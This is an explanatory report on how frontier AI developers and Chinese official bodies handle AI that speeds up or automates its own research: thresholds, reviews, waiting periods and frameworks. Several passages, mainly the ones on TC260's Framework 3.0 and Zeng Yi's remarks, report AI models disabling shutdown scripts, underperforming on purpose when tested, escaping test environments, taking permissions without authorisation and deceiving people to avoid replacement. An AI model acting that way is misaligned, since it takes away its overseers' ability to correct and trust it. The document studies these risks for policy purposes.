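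Anthropic's duty at this threshold is light. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whatever its competitors do. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable", covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Reaching the threshold therefore leads to more safety work but doesn't stop training or release. OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach, since it requires five times the old pace instead of twice, and it has a far stronger consequence.

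Anthropic also promises regular Risk Reports on its models. The company writes them, but version 3.2 gave more say to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's investors. The Trust can request an outside review of a report, and the reviewers need its approval. These changes don't give it the power to order the company to stop if the findings are bad.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

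Anthropic's estimate of how much AI sped up its research was soon close to the new threshold. Its public Risk Report of August 2026 called the gain significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version outside reviewers saw was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

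The reviewers were from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models. They calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and two is well within the uncertainty of any such estimate, and Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning.

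METR also studied how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and a clear measure of success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks. METR's doubling is also relative to the previous year, whereas the doubling in Anthropic's threshold is relative to 2018 to 2024.

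Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up research can show others how to do it. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. That is much better than having only Anthropic's word, but readers still have to trust a conclusion whose main support they can't see.

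Later in the autumn, Anthropic said that it did meet its threshold for automated research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer saying it has reached such a threshold of its own. The policy required only the work on Anthropic's roadmap. The company's further steps came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the end of November.

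### Google DeepMind's two levels

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. As first published, that edition had two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly the same total cost.

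The cost condition is unusual. An AI that could replace a research team but needed ten times the team's budget in computing would not count, because the company could not run many copies of it. The acceleration level depends on what has happened, while the automation level depends on what a model could do. OpenAI's framework has a similar difference between its speed-up and its superhuman agent.

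At both levels the framework recommends stronger protection against theft of the model, with the strictest protection for automation. It also calls for a review of the safety case before an outside release and, at the more advanced levels, before large-scale use inside Google. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough. Google presents the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too. This leaves Google room to do less when rivals do less, without the list of conditions that OpenAI sets for doing so.

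Google's models may be getting close to the acceleration level. Constantin reports that on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The company could say this without having found that its overall progress was substantially faster, so this is not a declaration that a model has reached the level.

### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that developers must slow down. On 30 November he said that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that work on safety and security is exempt.

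Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. The law would at first require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of the same idea.

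The two-week wait gives people time to look for hidden flaws in a new model before it could pass them on to its successor. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. For the next two weeks, its staff can test the model and look for signs of deception or sabotage while the previous model continues to help with research. In the middle of March, the new model can start writing training code and designing experiments for its successor.

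The IDAIS statement makes improvement conditional on human approval, but Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days even if nobody has approved the model. An unclear test result does not by itself extend the wait. However, a busy manager can turn approval into a formality by giving it without a proper review, and can't rush a fixed wait in the same way. The two would work better together. Another of Amodei's proposals would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to use a new frontier model internally, which could supply the human decision that the wait lacks.

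The exempt safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities research. If a new model builds a better automatic grader for training that catches more dishonest answers, this is safety research, but the grader might also make the next model more capable. Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and which models advance the frontier enough for the wait to apply.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold. If Anthropic's rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second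 by three and a half to five months. The model's uncertainty is very wide, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, so most of the ideas are ready when training begins. The 14-day wait has more effect because it recurs with every model and slows the research itself.

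The other measures are less directly about self-improvement. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. The staff moves could also slow research, though AI can now do part of their former work.

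The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he thought the proposal was to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he revised this to 85. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extreme capabilities, and six waits would add up to only 84 days.

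Häggström is right that 14 days is far too short if the aim is to gain enough time to solve alignment, and Lifland also recommends a longer wait. The wait is more useful as a trial, because Anthropic will learn whether it can keep a new model out of capabilities research at all, which lawmakers would need to know. Anthropic would presumably cite competition as its reason for not adopting the 60 days it proposed itself, since a few waits of that length could use up a lead of a few months. This is a good argument for a law, and it also means that voluntary waits will stay short as long as the race is close.

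### The case for thresholds

Amodei gives a good reason to prefer thresholds to a ban: recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. A ban needs a single cutoff, which may be so low that it forbids ordinary engineering or so high that it has no effect until the danger is near. A developer with several thresholds can begin with better security and add stronger measures as the risk grows.

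Thresholds also make it easier to focus on the systems that matter. None of these companies' levels would apply to a student who leaves a small model running overnight. Thresholds also impose little burden if the danger never appears. This is central to IFP's proposal, under which society would accept the loss from slower research only if companies automated most of it and the automation brought serious risks.

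The most practical advantage of thresholds is that companies can adopt them now. OpenAI stopped some of its training under its own framework, whereas nobody has enforced the IDAIS ban. Anthropic's threshold gave METR something specific to check, and the resulting dispute was about whether a number was above or below two. Measuring research speed has serious problems, but a dispute about whether a laboratory's staff had given "explicit approval and assistance" would have been much harder to settle.

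However, this argument for thresholds does not rule out other limits. A law could require safeguards at increasing levels of capability and also forbid companies to let AI build its successor unsupervised. Amodei's own proposals combine thresholds that block training when safety has not kept up with a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Companies that judge themselves

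The main objection is that the companies set the thresholds, judge whether they have reached them and can rewrite them. Anthropic did all three within a year. It replaced a level that it was struggling to rule out, reported in August that it was just below the new one, and chose a consequence mild enough that reaching the new level in November changed little. Each step has a reasonable explanation, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is revising its policy in good faith or avoiding an inconvenient promise.

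OpenAI's record has a similar weakness. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level while OpenAI was still promising the update. OpenAI therefore had to decide what the halt meant during the weeks when it had the most to lose by stopping, which is when a company has the strongest incentive to interpret its own rules leniently.

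Some revisions strengthen a policy. OpenAI's new monitoring rules went beyond its framework, and Anthropic gave its trust a role in choosing outside reviewers. A rule unchanged since 2023 would also be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But each company decides whether to tighten or loosen its own rules, and competition pushes towards loosening them. OpenAI's exception for rivals shows that it anticipated this pressure.

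Some people hope that competition can instead improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, so its rivals copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this sometimes works but thinks it is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which also encourages the others to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. The history of Anthropic's threshold supports part of this criticism. The company was more open about reaching the level than it had to be, but it also set an example of continuing after crossing its own warning threshold.

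Outside evaluators would help more than better wording. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee, and Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to do this. He also wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models, and he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Under such a law, a company could still write its own thresholds, but it would no longer make the final decision on whether it had crossed a dangerous one. For now, companies still make that decision, and because Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, Anthropic could end it without breaking any rule.

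## What do Chinese official documents say about self-improvement and self-awareness?

Chinese official bodies have mostly described the dangers of AI improving itself, while Western developers have specified the levels of ability at which they will add safeguards. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Both texts call for human control, but neither gives a specific test for developers to pass.

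### The wording before 2024

TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI and cybersecurity, raised self-improvement as early as 2019. In a white paper on AI security that year, it said that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. It also worried that algorithms could develop properties nobody designed, which it called "emergence" (涌现性), and that this would make opaque systems even harder to understand.

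The Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles that Xi Jinping proposed to other governments in October 2023, does not mention self-improvement. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), an AI risk report from the state research institute CAICT, highlights the Initiative's call for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The Initiative also says developers should keep AI under human control at all times, a phrase that TC260 and Party writers still use.

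"Controllable" (可控) in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford. An official who asked for controllable AI in 2023 may therefore have been worried about chatbots that criticise the Party rather than AI that escapes everyone's control.

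### Framework 1.0 looks ahead to self-aware AI

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (September 2024) set out the dangers of AI in one long list, together with countermeasures. The ethical risks included the possibility that AI would one day escape control. The committee thought AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware (自我意识), seek power and try to take control from people. The same group of risks included changes in people's attitudes to work and having children, so the framework did not yet single out loss of control.

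In this entry, TC260 listed copying but not self-improvement. Six months earlier, the IDAIS scientists had put both in their first red line. TC260 also listed self-awareness, which is not among the IDAIS red lines.

The Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the framework's first edition to a declaration and its second to an instruction manual.

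### Framework 2.0 adds human control

Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, still listed self-awareness as a risk and gave far more attention to control. According to China Daily (2025), TC260 added a governing principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control (失控). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the core aim was now to keep the technology under human control rather than just to prevent risks.

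*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which deals with loss of control first. It recommends a system of human control at "critical stages", so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". This is the closest the second edition comes to the approval clause in the IDAIS statement. If starting to train a successor model counts as a critical stage, people would have to make that decision. But, like the Global Call's version of the clause, the advice doesn't require people to help with the research. TC260 may also have been thinking mainly of systems already in use, such as one that runs a power grid.

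The second edition also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Geopolitechs, it also advises developers to have a way of returning to an earlier version of a model. This would be a useful safeguard for self-improvement if a team found a flaw in its newest model, but it wouldn't undo the damage if that model had already trained another or copied itself elsewhere.

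### Framework 3.0 and the "self-accelerating" trend

TC260 released the current edition on 14 September 2026. The committee organised research institutes and companies to write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, according to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

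The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise autonomously and improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升). It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

The word "already" is a large change from Framework 1.0, which treated AI escaping human control as a future possibility. It doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in June that recursive self-improvement was not here yet, because TC260 doesn't define the term in the preface and its description also fits Hubinger's broader sense. TC260 also gives no figure for the acceleration, so nobody could check its claim the way METR checked Anthropic's estimate.

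The committee is more tentative about the danger than about the trend. It presents loss of control as an open question, and the sentence doesn't specify who should be vigilant or what they should do, so a developer could agree with it without changing anything. China is also pursuing this technology. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the current Five-Year Plan treats artificial general intelligence as a separate track from general-purpose large models, and a growing number of Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising way to reach it.

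Framework 3.0 is more specific about what models do now. Framework 1.0 listed acquiring outside resources as a future danger, while Framework 3.0 includes it in an entry on models that behave unexpectedly. TC260 warns that a model may obtain system permissions and resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. Its examples from industry reports include models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. In another case, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and hacked into real systems. This closely resembles the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July, although the committee doesn't name a company.

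One entry on training data also bears on AI that builds AI. The committee warns that when developers repeatedly mix poor synthetic (AI-generated) data into training sets, errors and biases can accumulate until the model gets worse. This is a modest version of the fear that models will pass their flaws on to their successors. The preface, however, is about a loop that makes models more capable.

### What Framework 3.0 asks developers to do

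The framework's five principles don't require approval before AI improves AI, or limit how much of the research AI may do. The introduction to the principles makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and the first principle calls for a tolerant attitude to research and development. Regulators are to use sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can try new technology and correct mistakes. The committee also wants timely action against risks to human survival, and research into shared international rules for catastrophic risks. These aims could later justify a limit on self-improvement.

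The fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, comes closest to a prohibition. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses that keep AI under human control at all times. If this were a binding rule, it would forbid losing control of AI, but a company could still let AI do all its research as long as people could direct and stop it. On the loosest reading, the IDAIS clause has nearly the same effect, except that it also requires someone to approve the process.

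The committee apparently drew some red lines in this edition, even though it is a guidance document. The questions in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a copy of an interview from China's state broadcaster CCTV, describe the framework as setting out prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using open-source models. The release notice and CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary of the framework's priorities, do not mention any such rule for self-improvement. It would be very surprising for both to omit a ban on a major line of AI research, so the framework probably does not contain one.

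The framework could still slow automated research indirectly, through its treatment of AI agents. It lists the risk that people give an agent too much authority, letting it use tools or resources it shouldn't. An agent can only train a successor if it has access to the training code and enough computers. A company that gave each agent only the permissions for its current task would make unapproved self-improvement much harder, even if it never considered that risk. But this wouldn't restrain a company that wanted its agents to train a successor, because it could grant them the permissions.

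Testing could matter more. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes behind the framework, told CCTV News that the approach combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and that the tests should change as the technology does. If regulators do this well, Chinese developers would have less freedom to judge themselves than Western companies do under their own frameworks. But Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said in the same report that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Measuring how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research would be harder than any of these tests.

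*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five risk grades in the framework's second edition, which run from low to extremely serious. An assessor considers where and how widely people use the AI, and how intelligent it is. Framework 3.0 keeps these three factors and calls for measures that match the grade.

Suppose a company has a very capable model that only 300 of its researchers can use, and a weaker chatbot with 50 million users. The research model would probably rank higher on intelligence but much lower on scale. If the assessor gave the factors equal weight, the chatbot might get the higher grade, even though the research model is far more likely to help build a dangerous successor. The assessor could avoid this by treating AI research as an especially sensitive use, or by giving intelligence more weight.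 But as long as scale counts heavily, the grading works better for dangers to the public than for dangers that begin inside a laboratory.

### What does "self-awareness" mean?

自我意识 is an ordinary term in Chinese psychology for a person's awareness of themselves. Applied to AI, it could mean that a system has inner experiences, has goals of its own, or understands its situation, for example that someone is testing it.

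Judging by the order of the list in Framework 1.0, "self-awareness" most plausibly means that AI comes to have a will of its own. It comes after acquiring resources and copying itself, and before seeking power and taking control from people. Inner experience alone would not explain why an AI system seeks power, since a conscious system might be happy to follow instructions, but having its own goals would. Self-awareness probably doesn't mean the bid for control either, because that is a separate item on the list.

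This also helps to explain why self-awareness is listed with self-copying and acquiring resources. In all three, AI acts on its own behalf. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on a speech Xi gave in July, says AI should be a "trusted tool" (可信工具) for humanity. A tool doesn't copy itself, gather resources or want anything, so an AI that did any of these would no longer be one. The later phrase for recursive self-improvement fits this pattern and begins with the same word, 自我 ("self").

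Some Chinese scientists do use "self-awareness" to mean something closer to consciousness. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026) is an article on superintelligence in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, by Peng Fei, a commentator there, and Zeng Yi, the IDAIS signatory who proposed red lines for humans as well as AI. Zeng described superintelligence as close to a living being, with an "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) that would make it hard to understand and even harder to control. Because it may have self-awareness, he thought it would be safer if it developed empathy and moral intuition by itself than if it only followed values imposed by people.

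But Zeng's evidence about current models describes behaviour that doesn't require inner experience. Some models deceive people to avoid being replaced, and some hide their misconduct when they detect a test. Zeng also said the core dangers are failed alignment and loss of control, and argued that even a small difference between an AI's goals and human values could be catastrophic once the AI is powerful enough. This argument applies whether or not the AI is conscious.

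An AI system can also be dangerous without a will of its own. Almost any task gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it finish the task. TC260 uses similar reasoning, without assuming self-awareness, in Framework 3.0's entry on autonomous cyberattacks, where an agent breaks the rules and attacks other systems to achieve a legitimate goal.

Self-awareness would be a poor trigger for a rule about self-improvement. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and a model might build a better successor without being conscious or wanting anything for itself, so a regulator that waited for self-awareness could miss the whole process. The term is more useful as a warning about where AI might lead than as a description of what to forbid.

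### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi gave his speech on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. In January, he had raised loss of control at a meeting of the Party leadership, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

Xinhua lists four points in the speech, the first on open cooperation and innovation and the second on awareness of risk. Xi called for close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks (内生和衍生风险). In TC260's scheme, inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society. He also asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. Xinhua's commentary does not mention self-improvement.

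It isn't clear what Xi meant by loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese literature. In general use, the term can mean that a machine fails to operate as people intended, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A faulty factory robot could be out of control in the first sense even if people could still unplug it. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI that misbehaves, and is unsure whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way international safety researchers do.

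Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks it is significant that the warning was so prominent. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other topics. Lu suggests that they saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and that their view changed as the models approached the frontier. Another possible motive is to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

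Two months after Xi's speech, TC260 repeated his description of the current period of AI innovation in the preface to Framework 3.0. The committee also promised to seek answers to the four "questions of the age" about AI, the first of which, in Xinhua's version, is how people should get along with machines that begin to think. The framework's fifth principle uses the speech's list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency responses. Xinhua's commentary contains nothing like the framework's sentence about recursive self-improvement, so the committee may have gone further than Xi on this point.

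### The "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the global governance of AI, under the name Qing Yuan (青原). Qing Yuan (2026) argues that AI is hard to govern partly because it can develop new versions of itself (自主迭代). The article adds that the most advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), and that their future capabilities are hard to predict with traditional assessments.

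The article then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even pose a major risk to human survival.

Some Chinese readers prefer to translate 智能爆发 as "intelligence burst", according to the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is usually translated as 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding, while 爆发 can describe a volcanic eruption or a disease outbreak. A "burst" could mean only that AI is advancing very quickly. But Qing Yuan had already written about agents that continue to evolve by themselves, which makes Good's meaning more likely. The warning about human survival is equally serious under either translation.

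Qing Yuan also calls for "safety red lines that cannot be crossed" (不可逾越的安全红线), and in the same sentence asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to realise AI's full economic value. Qing Yuan doesn't specify what the red lines should forbid. A ban on unapproved self-improvement would fit the earlier warning, but so would a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. Qing Yuan notes that countries disagree about where to draw ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data.

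Qing Yuan's proposed remedy is quite different from Amodei's speed limit. Qing Yuan is concerned that governance is too slow and wants to speed it up by using AI for monitoring, safety tests and emergency responses, but does not call for slowing AI development. Zeng had been more cautious in January. As translated in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he concluded that "it is better to slow down a bit" than to seek quick success and lead society into irreversible danger. That was one scientist's opinion, and China Daily said his views did not necessarily represent its own.

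Observers disagree about how far the Qiushi article speaks for China's leaders. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, one of the Carnegie researchers who analysed Framework 2.0, considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Each reading has some evidence behind it. Qiushi would be very unlikely to publish a warning about human extinction that the leadership would find embarrassing, and the article presents its proposals as a way to carry out Xi's July speech. But Qing Yuan quotes Xi directly on several other points and not on the intelligence explosion. The article's practical suggestions are also much milder than its warning. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster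 relief. Fear of an intelligence explosion has probably become acceptable in high-level Party writing, though the leadership hasn't necessarily decided what to do about it.

Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the journal's website on 27 November, consists of excerpts from the article. They include the call for red lines but don't mention the intelligence explosion. This omission is weak evidence that anyone had second thoughts, because the excerpts reproduce the article's final part, on solutions, and leave out all the earlier parts about problems. They also link to the full article.

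### Which of these texts bind anyone?

None of these documents is a law. China does have binding rules on AI, but Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for these rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. National standards, some mandatory and others only recommended, rank below the binding rules. The frameworks rank lower still because TC260 issues them as guidance.

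Descriptions in English can make the frameworks seem stronger than they are. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, lists the first edition as "enacted". China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the third edition to the Chinese government, although it comes from a standards committee under a government regulator. CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) describes the third edition as a guiding document, not a mandatory law.

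| Text | Kind of document | Legal force | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws and regulations | Law | Binding | Rules that grew mainly out of concern about political content |
| National standards | Standard | Binding if mandatory | Rules on labelling AI-generated content, among others |
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | None | Warnings about self-awareness (1.0 and 2.0) and recursive self-improvement (3.0) |
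| Xi's speech of July 2026 | Leader's speech | None | A general warning about loss of control |
| Qing Yuan in Qiushi | Party commentary | None | A warning about an intelligence explosion and a call for red lines |
| Peng and Zeng in the People's Daily | Interview in a Party newspaper | None | A scientist's case for slowing down |

The documents' political influence doesn't match their legal force. Xi's speech has no legal force, but officials pay close attention to what he says, and TC260 soon built parts of the speech into the framework. A company that ignored the Qiushi article wouldn't break any rule, but its managers might reasonably expect more questions about loss of control.

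Guidance can also have consequences before it becomes law. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick for judging companies. Companies that follow it may also gain more of their customers' trust. Chinese developers therefore have good reason to take the framework seriously, but they would struggle to follow a warning that doesn't specify what to do.

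China can turn such guidance into binding rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after Framework 1.0, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by the following autumn. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. It could develop similar standards for agents' permissions or for tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown command, since an inspector can check both. A standard on recursive self-improvement would take longer, because the committee would first have to decide what counts as self-improvement and how much of it to allow.

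## What do Chinese developers and researchers say and do about self-improving AI?

Several leading Chinese developers openly want AI that improves itself, and at least one of their leaders also warns about it. Chinese researchers have written detailed safety rules that explicitly cover uncontrolled AI research. But companies have been slow to adopt such rules, and no Chinese developer appears to have published its own capability threshold for automated AI research.

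### What the companies say they are building

In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's main state-backed technology event. Luo predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Eight months later, Qiushi used a similar term in its warning about an intelligence explosion.

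Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Its co-founder Tang Jie regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. According to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Tang argues that systems able to improve their own development could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight.

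It is unclear what "fully self-training" covers. In machine learning, self-training can simply mean that a model learns from answers it has produced, while people still design the model and decide when to train it. If Zhipu means that the model will run the whole process, its plan is hard to reconcile with what its leaders have signed. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the IDAIS red line on self-improvement in Beijing, and Tang signed the Venice statement that kept it. The red line requires both explicit human approval and human assistance. Zhipu's managers could easily give approval, but a model that fully trained itself would have little human assistance unless setting goals and supplying computers counts.

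Jacquesthibs also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". For a company whose engineers already write code with AI, using AI to develop the next model is an obvious step. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. If their leaders expect progress to level off at around human ability, they would see self-improvement mainly as an efficient way to do research, and Good's intelligence explosion would seem remote. This is one observer's impression of a whole industry, and jacquesthibs adds that such views can shift quickly.

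### A roadmap to "the last AI built by humans"

Cost is another reason for interest in self-improving AI. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper examines how self-improvement could help with the rising amounts of money and computing power that advanced models need (Live Science, *Could AI ever build itself?*).

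The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels of self-improving AI. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary coding model.

| Level | What the AI does | What this might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | The model writes 10,000 practice problems to its engineers' specification |
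| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | It notices that its database code is slow and chooses extra training on databases |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release | It takes up chip design unprompted, and changes how it works as users correct it |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | It replaces its training method with one it has invented |

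The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this ladder. About 370 (75.4%) were at Levels 1 and 2, and about 29 (5.9%) were at Level 5. The levels measure how much control the AI has over the process, regardless of how well the process works. A student's small program that rewrites its own training method could therefore qualify for Level 5 even if it barely improves. There is no public example of an AI training a successor better than itself, and the researchers treat sustained gains over several generations of models as an open problem. Like the survey by Chen and colleagues, their count covers only published work.

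The researchers see coding as the clearest route to self-improvement because an AI can test a change to software immediately. Feedback is slower and more expensive in robotics, science and medicine. AI research falls in between. An agent can check in minutes whether a new training routine runs faster, but finding out whether a new idea works in a large model may take a long and costly training run.

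In the roadmap, people can still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases, even at Level 5. Protecting the evaluations is especially important because an AI that could redesign its own tests might make them easier and seem to improve when it had not.

These controls are still weaker than the IDAIS red line, which requires explicit approval. With a veto, a release goes ahead unless somebody objects. Control over resources is closer to approval, because the AI can't start a large training run until a person provides the computers. But Level 5 allows these controls without requiring them, so a system that nobody supervised would get the same label.

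The Rundown AI contrasts the roadmap, which presents self-improvement as a milestone, with the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which treat it as a risk. The contrast arises partly because these are different kinds of document. OpenAI also describes an automated AI researcher as one of its main goals when it writes about its plans, and Chinese researchers also treat uncontrolled AI research as a danger when they write about safety. People from Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write the roadmap, and the lab also co-wrote China's best-known framework for managing frontier AI risks.

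### The yellow and red lines of the Shanghai framework

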